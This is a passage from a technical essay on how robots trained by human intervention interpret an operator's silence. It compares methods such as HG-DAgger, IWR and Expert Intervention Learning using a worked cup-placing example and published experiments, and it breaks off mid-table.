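Mandlekar and colleagues compared training with and without silence on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm threads a rod through a ring. In the other, it puts a pod into a coffee machine and closes the lid. Training began with 30 demonstrations. Three sessions followed, each lasting until the operator had supplied about a third as many correction steps as the demonstrations contained. Afterwards the researchers trained every method on the recordings gathered with every other method, so that none could win merely by having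 collected better data. These are the success rates for threading, with one operator:

| Recordings gathered with | Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | Silence added, no reweighting | Silence added, corrections weighted to half (IWR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| No reweighting | 72.0% | 74.7% | 84.7% |
| IWR | 81.3% | 86.0% | 87.3% |

Adding silence without any reweighting raised success by 3 to 5 points. That could be chance, since the figures are averages of three training runs with a spread of up to 8 points.

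The difference between HG-DAgger and IWR is larger. After three sessions there were about as many correction steps as demonstration steps, so corrections already made up roughly half of HG-DAgger's training data. IWR also gives corrections half the weight and, according to Liu and colleagues, divides the other half between the demonstrations and the robot's own actions. The two methods therefore differ mainly in whether they also train on the operator's silence, meaning the actions the robot took without being corrected. The success rate was 6 to 13 points higher when those actions were included, and about 16 points higher on the coffee task with three operators.

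Liu and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method, varying the weight of corrections on two simulated tasks. Policies did best when corrections made up half of the training signal. Performance fell when the researchers raised the weight to its maximum, which excludes the robot's own actions and leaves only human data. They attribute the drop to a lack of variety in the remaining data.

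They also report two results that are evidence against copying everything an operator doesn't stop. When they treated the two seconds before a takeover like any other robot action, the policy got worse. Plain behavior cloning on the recordings made with Sirius, without any weights, also did clearly worse than Sirius. They attribute this to copying suboptimal behavior.

The researchers also tested which silent recordings are worth storing. They tried five rules for discarding attempts when they could keep only 500, out of more than 3,000 for one task and 1,600 for the other. One rule discarded the attempts with the most interventions, on the theory that uninterrupted successes make better examples. The opposite rule discarded the attempts with the fewest interventions, and it was the only one that matched or beat keeping everything. The policy also converged twice as fast under that rule.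 Most of the uninterrupted attempts were evidently redundant, but this doesn't show that they are bad examples, because the winning rule also saved the most corrections.

All of these experiments measure how often the robot completes the task, so a rod that scrapes through the ring on the second try counts the same as one that goes straight in. Training on the behavior nobody stopped clearly helped the robots succeed, but we can't tell from success rates whether it also kept them clumsy.

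### The cup robot after training

The cup example makes that second effect visible, because it gives every way of placing the cup a value. Suppose the robot starts out with a mediocre policy that chooses A, B, C, D and E with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 40%, 25% and 15%. Its mean value is

0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.40 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 0 = 5.1

The operator stays silent for A, B and C, which together make up 60% of the attempts. In the other 40% she recognizes D or E early, takes over and does B. The robot then imitates whatever the engineers put into its training set. For simplicity, this example leaves the unfinished starts of D and E out of that set, much as Sirius leaves out the seconds before a takeover.

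| Training set | A | B | C | D | E | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 15% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 5.1 |
| Silent attempts only | 8% | 25% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 6.8 |
| Silent attempts and corrections | 5% | 55% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 7.3 |
| The same, corrections weighted to half | 4% | 63% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 7.4 |
| Corrections only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.0 |

Copying the behavior nobody stopped improves on the initial policy because it eliminates the dropped cups and the slow placements. Silence is also a better filter than success alone. *Mulligan* (2026) includes two baselines that work without an operator. One retrains the robot on all of its own attempts, and the other retrains it only on the successful ones. In the cup example, the first would leave the mean value at 5.1, and the second would raise it to 6.0 if every attempt except a dropped cup counts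 as a success.

Then the improvement ends, because in the next session the robot does only A, B and C, and the operator has no reason to step in. The new recording contains 5% A, 55% B and 40% C, so if the robot trains on silent attempts and corrections in their natural proportions, it learns the same policy again. It still bumps the neighboring plate in two out of five attempts, as often as on the first day, and further sessions won't change that.

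Giving old corrections extra weight helps a little. If the engineers keep them at half the training signal and combine them with the latest silent attempts, the mean value rises from 7.4 to 7.7 and then to 7.9. But the mean is approaching 8, the value of the operator's own method. The share of A halves with every retraining because the corrections contain no examples of A.

A is also easy to lose by accident. If the robot does A in one attempt out of twenty on average, there is a 36% chance that a session of twenty attempts contains no A. A robot that copies such a session perfectly will never do A again. The operator wouldn't notice anything wrong, since she is as silent about B and C as she was about A.

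This calculation simplifies several things. The robot chooses only once per attempt, so a mistake never leads to a situation it hasn't seen. It reproduces the proportions in its training set exactly, but many real robots carry out only the action their policy rates most likely. That would be B for a robot trained on silence and corrections, and C for one trained on silence alone. The robot also doesn't generalize, whereas a neural network might apply something it learned about smooth movement with one cup to another.

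### Why people copy silence anyway

Training on corrections alone gives the best result in the table, but in the experiments it did worse than training on both corrections and silence. Much of this difference arises because the table covers only one step, placing the cup. A real robot first has to find the cup, grasp it and carry it to the rack. If it already does these things well, the operator takes over only at the rack, so her corrections contain no grasping. A policy trained only on those corrections can get worse at the earlier steps, except for whatever skill the original demonstrations preserve. Learning from corrections alone also has theoretical weaknesses.

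Silent stretches contain the steps that already work. Mandlekar and colleagues describe them as regularization because they keep the new policy close to the previous one. This helps as long as the old behavior is better than what an unconstrained policy might drift into, even if it isn't excellent. The same pull toward the old policy also preserves C in the cup example, so it causes both the benefit and the harm.

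Silent examples also require nothing from the operator but her attention. At 20 commands a second, a 30-second attempt yields 600 examples. Mandlekar and colleagues use these figures to explain why nobody wants to label each step by hand, as DAgger would require. But Korkmaz and Bıyık show that quantity alone isn't enough. In their simulations, several methods started from the same weak policy without any demonstrations. They report that the imitation-based methods overfitted because the small datasets consisted mostly of steps at which nobody intervened.

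Whether it does harm to copy the attempts an operator didn't stop depends on what the operator lets through. In the cup example, each A in the training set is worth 2 more than the operator's own B, and each C is worth 2 less. If the operator stops everything worse than C, keeping the attempts that were let through is therefore better than training on corrections alone whenever the robot does A more often than C. But the initial policy does C eight times as often as A.

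The problem disappears with a strict operator, because if the burden of stepping in were 1 instead of 3, she would also stop C. Copying both silence and corrections would then give 5% A and 95% B, for a mean value of 8.1, slightly more than from copying corrections alone. If the burden were 5, she would let D pass as well, and the mean value would be only 6.3.

A good initial policy has a similar effect. If the robot starts with 40% A, 40% B, 15% C and 5% D, its mean value is 8.3. Training it on both the behavior nobody stopped and the corrections raises this to 8.5. Training it on corrections alone would lower the mean to 8, because the robot would unlearn A.

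In the study of robot competence, people let more failures pass when the robot performed poorly. If operators behave this way in training, they are most lenient when the robot has the most bad habits, and a robot that copies whatever they let pass would preserve those habits.

### How developers of large robot models use silence

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers first train it on data from many tasks, then refine it for a particular task in a phase called post-training. Much of the post-training data comes from robots working under supervision, and the systems of 2025 and 2026 differ in how they use the parts that nobody interrupted.

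Some methods score the robot's actions instead of relying on the operator's silence. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) uses a learned value function to label the robot's own actions, so an action gets no credit just because nobody stopped it. The method labels every correction positive, which the paper calls reasonable if human experts always correct well. In the *Q-OIL* recordings, however, corrections were often no better than the robot's own actions.

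*ALOE* (2026) describes a system that stores every attempt, including failures, and trains a critic, a network that estimates the value of actions, to tell the successes from the failures. Its operator steps in when the robot is about to do something unsafe, such as dropping a phone. If the robot fails or runs out of time, she resets the scene to the point of failure and shows how to finish. She therefore lets some attempts continue that she would never accept, and a robot trained to copy everything she didn't interrupt would learn to repeat those failures. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), advises developers to keep every episode, including failures, because training methods can now use labels or scores to learn from them.

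*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates actions nobody interrupted from demonstrations, though its system uses reinforcement learning on a smaller policy. Every step goes into a general store of experience, but only steps taken by a human or an automated helper also go into the store of demonstrations. The system can therefore learn from the robot's uninterrupted actions without treating them as examples to follow.

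Other developers still use imitation but restrict what the robot may imitate. For a robot hand with many joints, *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) follows HG-DAgger and adds the operator's corrections to the data. She can also pick a moment from the last five seconds to start her correction from, so a late reaction matters less.

*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives corrections half the total training weight, as IWR and Sirius do. When an attempt involved interventions, it keeps only the part from the last takeover to the completion of the task. This discards the robot behavior that the operator let pass before that takeover but keeps what the operator let pass afterward, which at least ended in success. Over three rounds, success rates on pulling out a tissue and grasping a plush toy rose by 20% and 30%, respectively, compared with a model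 trained on the same amount of data collected in advance. Han and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the weighting.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, come closest to stating the problem with reading an operator's silence as approval. They warn that training on unedited recordings can teach a robot to imitate avoidable failures, but that discarding every imperfect attempt wastes useful recoveries. They therefore use a separate model to divide the robot's uninterrupted behavior into segments where it makes progress, stands idle, heads toward failure or recovers from a mistake. The next round of training uses only the progress and recovery segments, together with the human data.

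Across four tasks, adding these segments made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large as it was with the human takeover data alone. The gain in throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, was 1.2 to 3.4 times as large. Throughput matters here because it drops when a robot is slow, even if the robot still succeeds. The comparison shows that adding the edited segments helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the editing. Silence also means less here than it did with the cup operator, since one person on the floor watched twelve robots at once and could easily miss a clumsy movement that she would otherwise have stopped.

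## What can a robot learn if silence means only "good enough"?

Behavior cloning trains a robot to imitate every action its operator let pass, including those she merely tolerated. In Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), her silence means only that the action has to score better than a threshold, and the robot doesn't have to repeat it. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and the 2021 paper with the rally car, by Spencer and colleagues, added proofs and another experiment. EIL seems to be the first method that explicitly applies the tolerance reading to robot takeovers.

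In a published conference review of the 2020 paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, one reviewer objected that the idea wasn't new because researchers in interactive machine learning had long used implicit feedback. The reviewer's examples included work by Loftin and colleagues on trainers who stay silent. The objection is fair to the general idea, but the trainers in those experiments gave rewards and punishments, whereas a robot operator who takes over shows the robot what to do. The paper was new in combining her demonstrations with a threshold for everything she let pass.

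### The good-enough region

Spencer and colleagues assume that the operator judges the robot one step at a time and considers certain pairs of situation and action good enough. They call this acceptable set G. While the robot stays inside G, she doesn't intervene, even if she would have acted differently herself. As soon as it leaves G, she takes over and brings it back.

Some supervisors don't tolerate actions that differ from their own. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) compares two automated teachers in a driving simulator. One intervened whenever the student acted differently from how it would have acted, so the student's car stayed behind the vehicle in front. The other intervened only when it could propose a higher-value action, and it let the student pull out and overtake. Silence from the stricter teacher would mean that the student had done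 exactly what the teacher would have done. EIL assumes an operator more like the lenient one.

A robot that only has to stay inside G needs to learn less than one that has to act optimally. It needs to know only whether each action is inside G, not how good the action is. Spencer and colleagues argue that learning to act optimally everywhere would require asking the expert everywhere, whereas interventions are enough to locate the boundary of G.

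### Three constraints on a cost

The robot learns a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and always chooses the action with the lowest cost. Lower costs are better, the opposite of the value Q. The cost only has to put actions on the correct side of a threshold B and, where the operator has shown what to do, in the correct order. It doesn't have to predict how the rest of the task will go, as a value does in reinforcement learning. The choice of B is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every cost would shift it, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0.

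After each attempt, a computer divides the recording into three parts. Each part imposes a constraint on the cost, and a loss measures how much the current cost function violates that constraint.

| Part of the recording | Constraint | Loss for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | c(s, a) ≤ 0 | max(0, c(s, a)) |
| Last steps before an intervention | c(s, a) > 0 | max(0, −c(s, a)) |
| Correction | c(s, a) < c(s, a′) for every other action a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, c(s, a) − c(s, a′)) |

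These are *hinge losses*, which are zero as long as the constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation. A silent action with a cost of 2 adds a loss of 2, but one with a cost of −1 or −5 adds nothing. This puts the tolerance reading in mathematical form, because training lowers the cost of a silent action only as far as the threshold.

The robot needs both the constraint on silence and the constraint on the steps before an intervention to learn a boundary. With only the first, it could give everything a negative cost, and with only the second, it could give everything a positive one. The total loss is the sum of the losses for these two constraints plus λ times the correction loss, with λ = 1 in the car experiments. If λ is very large, the correction loss outweighs almost everything else, and the method turns into HG-DAgger.

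### How far back does a mistake go?

Spencer and colleagues chose to count the 15 steps before an intervention as bad, which is about 3 meters of driving for their small car. They chose 15 because the car's controller plans 15 steps ahead, so by the time the car reaches a bad place, the controller has been planning to go there for about 15 steps. They consider this planning horizon more important than the driver's reaction time, which is usually much shorter. Sirius discards the last 15 robot actions before a takeover, whereas EIL uses them as examples of what to avoid.

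A training run with the car lasts 50 to 70 steps, so the window covers between a fifth and nearly a third of a run. Good driving gets labeled as bad if the window is too long, and the start of the mistake gets labeled as acceptable if it is too short. One reviewer asked how mislabeled steps would affect learning. Spencer and colleagues report that with poorly chosen windows, performance gradually declines to about the level of HG-DAgger.

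Later researchers have had to make this choice for their own tasks. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), which uses EIL for comparison, tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) borrows the labeling scheme for cars with human drivers. In its version, the bad stretch begins shortly before the driver takes over and ends shortly before she hands back control, since she needs time to get out of the bad situation.

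EIL can also mark the beginning of a correction as bad, even though the robot is supposed to imitate the operator there. Both labels can be correct, because when a car is skidding toward a wall, even the best available action may have a cost above 0. Spencer and colleagues found it unnecessary to mark any part of a skilled driver's correction this way.

### The cup robot with a threshold

Suppose the cup robot has a separate cost for each of its five ways of placing the cup and learns only from silence and stops. It starts with costs of −1 for A, −2 for B, −3 for C, −4 for D and 1 for E. Since D has the lowest cost, the robot tries D first, and the operator stops it. Training raises the cost of D above 0, so next time the robot does C. The operator stays silent, and since C's cost is already below 0, the loss is zero and the costs stay the same. From then on the robot does C, which has a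 value of 6.

If the starting costs of A and C had been swapped, the robot would have settled on A, for a value of 10. The operator would have behaved the same way, stopping the robot once and then staying silent. In this example, silence can never make the robot switch to another way of placing the cup, so the robot stays with the first acceptable way it tries, which is determined by its starting costs.

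Corrections determine which action the robot picks if it can apply them to the original choice. After stopping D, the operator does B, so the robot must rank B above the other four actions, including A, which is worth more. The robot then always does B, for a value of 8. This is better than the 7.3 it reached by copying both silence and corrections, because EIL doesn't require it to keep doing C.

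In practice, the operator takes over when the arm is already partway through its clumsy movement. Her correction shows what to do from there, which isn't quite the same as showing which movement to start. Whether the robot learns to start the right movement depends on how it generalizes from the correction.

### What the theory guarantees

A robot that changes its policy encounters new situations, and a cost function that fit the old ones may fail there. EIL handles this as DAgger does. In each round, the robot runs its current policy, the computer sorts the new recording and adds it to the earlier ones, and training finds the cost function with the lowest total loss on all of them. After N rounds, the engineers keep whichever of the N policies does best in a validation test.

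Spencer and colleagues analyze this loop as a repeated game in which each round presents the robot with a new loss. Let ε be the average loss of the single cost function that would have done best over all N rounds, chosen with hindsight. Let γ be the *regret*, which is how much more the robot lost on average than that cost function would have. Then at least one of the N policies has an expected loss of at most

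ε + γ

in the situations that it brings about itself. The proof takes two steps. By the definition of regret, the average loss of the N policies is at most ε + γ, and the best policy can't be worse than the average.

With more rounds, γ approaches zero. This guarantee requires the losses to be convex (bowl-shaped), so that training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. They are convex if the cost is a weighted sum of features, as in the car experiments. You can still use the method with a neural network, but you lose the guarantee. More data doesn't reduce ε, which depends on how low a loss the best available cost function can reach.

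When applied to corrections alone, the theorem guarantees only that the robot will imitate the operator's recoveries well. The robot may still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding interventions. Spencer and colleagues show this with a robot at a fork. Going right is fine, but going left leads to a second fork, where the operator always takes over and goes left.

| Choice at the first fork | Choice at the second fork | Bad steps | Mismatches with the corrections |
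|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger learns only from the last column. It can learn to go left twice, which matches every correction but forces the operator to intervene every time. EIL also marks the first left turn as bad. Training on corrections alone worked well in the cup example because the operator took over early enough to make the crucial choice herself, but here the robot has already made that choice when she takes over.

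Spencer and colleagues apply the theorem to silence and stops alone and conclude that a robot can learn a near-optimal policy from an emergency-stop button. "Near-optimal" here means staying inside G, so the result doesn't guarantee anything about performance above the threshold. Even the guarantee of staying inside G needs a further condition, because a low loss doesn't always mean few interventions.

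Suppose the cup robot starts with a cost of 1 for D and 2 for every other action. It chooses D, and the operator stops it. Stopped actions should have a cost above 0, and D already does, so the loss is zero and the robot learns nothing. It will keep choosing D, and she will keep stopping it, because its cost for D is correctly above 0 but still lower than its cost for anything else. Stop signals alone are enough only if the robot starts with low costs for untried actions, or if what it learns elsewhere lowers those costs. A correction avoids the problem because it gives the operator's action a lower cost than all the others, wherever the threshold lies.

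### A small car in a hallway

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At every step, its controller compares 64 short paths, picks the one with the lowest cost and carries out only that path's first steering command. The cost is a constant plus a weighted sum of four features: whether the path crosses a boundary, how sharply it curves, how close it comes to an obstacle and how far it strays from a rough reference path. The robot had to learn only five numbers. Every method started with the same very bad values for these numbers and one complete demonstration. The car practiced separately in a straight hallway and on a sharp right turn.

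The simulated operator used a cost function with the same features as the robot's but different weights. It took over when the cost of the car's chosen path exceeded a fixed threshold and handed back control when the cost dropped below it. EIL learned faster than behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger on both stretches, measured by either total steps or steps under the operator's control. This test favors EIL because the simulated operator follows exactly the rule EIL assumes and uses a cost function the robot can represent.

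A human driver supervised the real car. She was told to step in as consistently as possible, based on the risk of collision and on jerkiness, which the researchers measured by how fast the steering angle changed. The table shows how much data each method needed before the car consistently took the right turn without a collision. The last two columns describe how it drove after 24 rounds.

| Method | Steps driven by the human | Total steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
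|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Behavior cloning never learned to avoid collisions. EIL learned to after about a minute of human driving, but HG-DAgger needed fewer human steps and half as many steps in total. EIL's advantage was its smoother final policy, which was 38% less jerky than HG-DAgger's and close to the human's driving. HG-DAgger's car wove back and forth, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to training data made up largely of abrupt recoveries.

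One reviewer thought the comparison might be unfair because HG-DAgger had received much less data. That objection doesn't affect the jerkiness scores, since the researchers measured them after the same number of rounds for every method. But the results come from one driver on one turn, and the table doesn't show how much they would vary if the experiment were repeated.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from silence. Unlike HG-DAgger, EIL treats silent steps as acceptable and the steps before a takeover as bad, and the researchers didn't test the two separately. They attribute the smoother driving to both, and describe the driver's silence as "implicit approval" of smooth steering. But their constraint holds equally well if the driver found the steering merely tolerable.

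### How strict should the operator be?

Simulating the operator let Spencer and colleagues vary its strictness precisely. They tried five cost thresholds from −1, where the operator intervened very readily, to 1, where it hardly ever did. They measured how far the robot's choices fell short of the operator's after 200 steps. The robot learned best at an intermediate threshold.

A strict operator has to do much of the driving, and because she prevents the robot's mistakes, the robot sees few of the situations they would lead to. If she is extremely strict, G is empty and the method amounts to behavior cloning. A lax operator gives the robot hardly any corrections or stops to learn from. Spencer and colleagues advise operators who can be patient to lean toward intervening less.

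Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How To Guide Your Learner*, derive a similar trade-off mathematically. In their model, the operator takes over whenever the robot's action is worth less than hers by more than p. If a task has H steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the robot's total reward falls short of the operator's by at most

pH + δεH²

Here δ is the share of steps at which she takes over, and ε is the robot's error rate when imitating data from those steps. The term pH covers errors she tolerates, which may contribute as much as p at every step. The term δεH² covers imperfect imitation, where one error leads to others. The following example uses H = 100, ε = 0.01 and invented values of δ.

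| Threshold p | Share of interventions δ | Tolerated errors | Imperfect imitation | Maximum shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50 | 2 | 52 |

At p = 0 the operator does everything, and the formula gives the known limit for behavior cloning. These limits are for the worst case, so a real robot may do much better. The formula also applies to a robot that trains only on the steps where the operator took over, so it can't show what silence adds.

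Liu and colleagues built an algorithm, AdapMen, that adjusts the threshold during training to keep the two terms equal. In a driving simulator, the threshold fell as the robot improved, so the simulated teacher became stricter. There is a hint in the study of robot competence that human operators also become stricter as their robot improves. If they do, this may be good teaching.

### When the expert is inconsistent

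The driver of the small car was told to be consistent. One reviewer doubted that people would normally behave as EIL assumes, because their idea of "good enough" changes over time and they don't apply it evenly. In the 2020 paper, Spencer and colleagues planned a study with less consistent operators. The 2021 paper instead contains a simulation with an inconsistent neural network as the operator.

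Spencer and colleagues used a simplified version of CarRacing, a computer game in which a car follows a track seen from above. The robot only had to steer left, right or straight ahead, based on an image shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The neural network that played the operator often gave very different scores to similar situations, so it let some bad situations pass and intervened in some good ones. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but both soon stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues conclude that an inconsistent or suboptimal expert limits how good the robot can become. The test doesn't separate these two problems, because the same network decided when to intervene and what to do next.

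More training doesn't help when the constraints contradict each other. If an operator sometimes stops an action and sometimes lets it pass in what looks like the same situation, no cost can satisfy both constraints. The hinge losses resolve the conflict in a peculiar way. Suppose the cup operator lets C pass nine times and stops it once. The total loss is

9 × max(0, c) + max(0, −c)

and it is lowest when c is exactly 0. If she lets C pass once and stops it nine times, the best cost is again 0. The frequency of her interventions makes no difference, although most people would take it as a strong hint about how much she dislikes C.

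Another reviewer was concerned about operators who vary their corrections. If a driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, some corrections imply that the left should have a lower cost, and others imply the reverse. The best compromise is to give both sides the same cost, which is harmless if they are equally safe and still have a lower cost than driving straight ahead. But if costs are built from a few shared features, the compromise may also affect other situations.

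There is some evidence from real people. When Liu and colleagues used a person instead of a trained policy as the expert in their driving simulator, every method did worse. HG-DAgger, which lets the person choose when to intervene, did only slightly better than behavior cloning, although he tried his best. AdapMen, which did best, compares his action with the robot's at every step and switches control automatically, so a step without an intervention no longer reflects his judgment. The driver-satisfaction study also rejected interactive imitation learning, on the grounds that it works well only with consistent interventions.

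### What the threshold leaves open

Since silence is the same for every cost below 0, something else must determine which acceptable action the robot prefers. In the cup example, it was the starting costs or the corrections. For the small car, the preference also depends on the features. Suppose a driver takes over whenever the car comes within 20 centimeters of a wall, and the robot learns to give more weight to the distance from obstacles. Because the cost is a weighted sum, a path 60 centimeters from the wall now looks better than one at 30, even though the driver was silent about both.

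This can be what the operator wants. Spencer and colleagues hope that interventions at the edge of a track will teach a robot that driving near the middle is much better. But the preference for the middle comes from the choice of features, and the same mechanism could make a robot far too cautious if its cost function always decreased with distance from obstacles.

The real car trained with EIL may have learned what its human driver tolerated instead of what she preferred. It kept an average distance of only 0.396 meters from obstacles, while she kept 0.675 meters when she drove. She was instructed to intervene over likely collisions and jerky steering, so she had no reason to take over when the car drove closer to the wall than she would have, as long as it drove smoothly and hit nothing.

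However, this is weak evidence, because the other methods also drove closer than she did. HG-DAgger averaged 0.437 meters without learning from silence. Behavior cloning learned from her driving alone and came closest, at 0.341 meters, though its collisions probably lowered that figure. The shared features, the controller or the reference path, which could cut through obstacles, may have drawn every car toward the wall. To test whether tolerance was the cause, researchers would have to vary how close to the wall the driver lets the car go and see whether the car's final distance changes too.

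*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, which shares an author with the EIL papers, gives a more extreme example in simulation. A spacecraft has to land on the moon, and a supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground, so it never triggered a stop but also never landed. A supervisor who watches only for danger would not step in, though a human operator who reacts to stalled progress presumably would.

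Several policies may tie for the fewest interruptions from an operator. The same paper measures how much her interventions leave undecided as the difference in total reward between the best and worst of these policies. In the cup example, the difference is 4, between always doing A and always doing C. It falls to 2 for a stricter operator who also stops C. The paper also proves that no rule for choosing among such policies is always right, because whichever policy the rule selects, another would be better under some possible set of preferences.

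Spencer and colleagues answer that users often don't care to distinguish between acceptable solutions. If so, the car may drive at any safe distance from the wall, and nothing is missing from the method. In their discussion, they limit their claim to a consistent expert and to tasks where reaching a threshold is enough. It is uncertain whether the right turn was such a task, because the driver kept much farther from obstacles than the car did, and the researchers don't report asking her whether the difference mattered.

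## Can silence rank behaviors that are all acceptable?

Under EIL's loss, silence has no further effect once an action's cost is below the threshold. Whether a different loss could extract more information from the same recording depends on how the operator decides to step in. If she applies the same sharp threshold every time, her silence gives no information about the order of A, B and C, however long the recording. If she is a little inconsistent, or if several operators have different thresholds, how often they interrupt each behavior reveals some of that order.

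### Why a sharp threshold hides the order

Let x be one of the five ways of placing the cup. With a sharp threshold τ,

P(silence | x) = 1 if Q(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The robot makes many attempts, and the probability of the whole recording is the product of the probabilities for the single attempts. Now take two value functions, Q₁ and Q₂, that put the same behaviors above the threshold. They give every attempt the same probability, so they give the recording the same probability too. By Bayes' rule,

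P(Q₁ | recording) / P(Q₂ | recording) = P(Q₁) / P(Q₂)

The right-hand side is the odds before the robot made its first attempt. A million silent attempts would leave them where they were.

| Value function | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Order of A, B and C reversed | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| No difference among A, B and C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

B is worth 8 in every row, so the operator's threshold stays at 5 and she stops only D and E. Her corrections don't determine the order either. She always does B after taking over, but that could be because B is best or because she isn't skilled enough to do A.

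Researchers who infer rewards from human behavior call this problem *partial identifiability*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes each kind of data by the groups of reward functions it can't distinguish. For silence under a known sharp threshold, each group contains all value functions under which the same behaviors are acceptable.

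The gap also affects what a robot does. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* considers robots that learn to avoid being stopped and get a small bonus for varying their actions. It proves that if some policy is never stopped, then as the bonus shrinks toward zero, the robot behaves as if every permitted action earned a reward of zero. The cup robot would do A, B and C a third of the time each, for a mean value of 8. That average is decent, but the robot hasn't learned that A is better than C.

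### Silence as a choice between two options

One way around the negative result is to assume that the operator makes mistakes, and makes them more often when the stakes are small. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human behavior as choices from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. A person with an off switch can press it or do nothing. To compare these options, the paper translates each into robot behavior. If she does nothing, the robot completes its trajectory, and if she presses the switch, it stays where it is for the remaining time.

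Suppose she always picks the better option. Pressing the switch then shows that staying put is at least as good as continuing, and by the same logic her silence shows that

r(continue) ≥ r(stay put)

where r is the total reward. This is the tolerance reading again, with the worth of a halted robot as the threshold.

Jeon and colleagues also give a version for imperfect choices, the *Boltzmann model*, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. For the off switch it becomes

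P(silence) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(continue) − r(stay put))))

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 1 and a robot halted with the cup in its gripper is worth 5, she stays silent for 99% of A's attempts, 95% of B's and 73% of C's. Her silence during an attempt is now evidence that the behavior has a higher value, even among behaviors she would usually accept.

In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model from satisficing and call the two equivalent. They describe a satisficing person as one whose *average* reward reaches a satisfactory level, and then choose the most random probabilities that give that average. Simon's house seller, however, applies her standard to each offer. Suppose someone picks among the five ways of placing the cup and accepts anything worth at least 5, without further preference. She picks A, B and C a third of the time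 each, for an average of 8. A Boltzmann chooser with the same average picks A about 46% of the time, B 27%, C 16%, D 9% and E 3%. The Boltzmann chooser's choices reveal the complete order, while the threshold chooser's reveal only which behaviors she accepts. The derivation therefore doesn't show that a satisficing operator's silence contains a ranking, because the ranking comes from applying the standard to the average instead of to each option.

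Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot can be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose halting the robot is worth 2 to the operator, but she can also take over and do B, which is worth 5 to her after subtracting the burden of stepping in. A robot that accounts only for the off switch will infer from her silence that its behavior was worth at least 2, when it was actually worth at least 5.

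A person with an off switch compares the robot's planned trajectory only with shorter versions of it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explicitly treats a stop as a choice of when the trajectory should end. Someone who lets the robot finish has preferred the whole trajectory to its shorter versions, but she hasn't compared it with a different way of doing the task.

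This limits what a robot can learn from stops, even with unlimited data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features and examines which weights remain possible after different kinds of feedback. In the paper's example environment, emergency stops left the largest range of possible weights, both with five pieces of feedback and with unlimited feedback. With unlimited feedback, direct comparisons between trajectories left the smallest range. The analysis covered stops, but silence implies a comparison between the same two trajectories, with only the preference reversed.

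### A rule with noise and expectations

Korkmaz and Bıyık built MILE around a noisy rule for an operator who can take over. Leaving out some detail, it is

P(operator intervenes) = Φ(Q(own action) − E[Q(robot's action)] − c)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. It is one half at z = 0, close to 0 for large negative z and close to 1 for large positive z. Under this rule, which researchers call a *probit* rule, the operator steps in when her own action would be better than the robot's by more than c, the burden of stepping in, plus some random noise. Without the noise, it is the rule from the cup example.

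The E stands for an average over what the operator expects the robot to do, since she has to decide whether to step in before she sees its next action. Korkmaz and Bıyık explain this with the example of a robot arm moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person steps in because she predicts the arm will knock the jar over. If the jar is plastic, she makes the same prediction but is less likely to step in, because the outcome wouldn't be as bad.

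The operator's expectations also limit what the robot can learn from her silence. Suppose the cup robot switches unpredictably between A and C. Before it moves, she expects an average value of 8, so she is equally likely to stay silent whether A or C follows. Her likelihood of staying silent can differ between A and C only once the movement has shown her which is coming. The cup example assumes that she sees this early.

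### Twenty silent trials

With the noise at its standard size of 1, the operator's own value at 8 and c at 3, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Behavior | Value | Own value − robot's value − c | Probability of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
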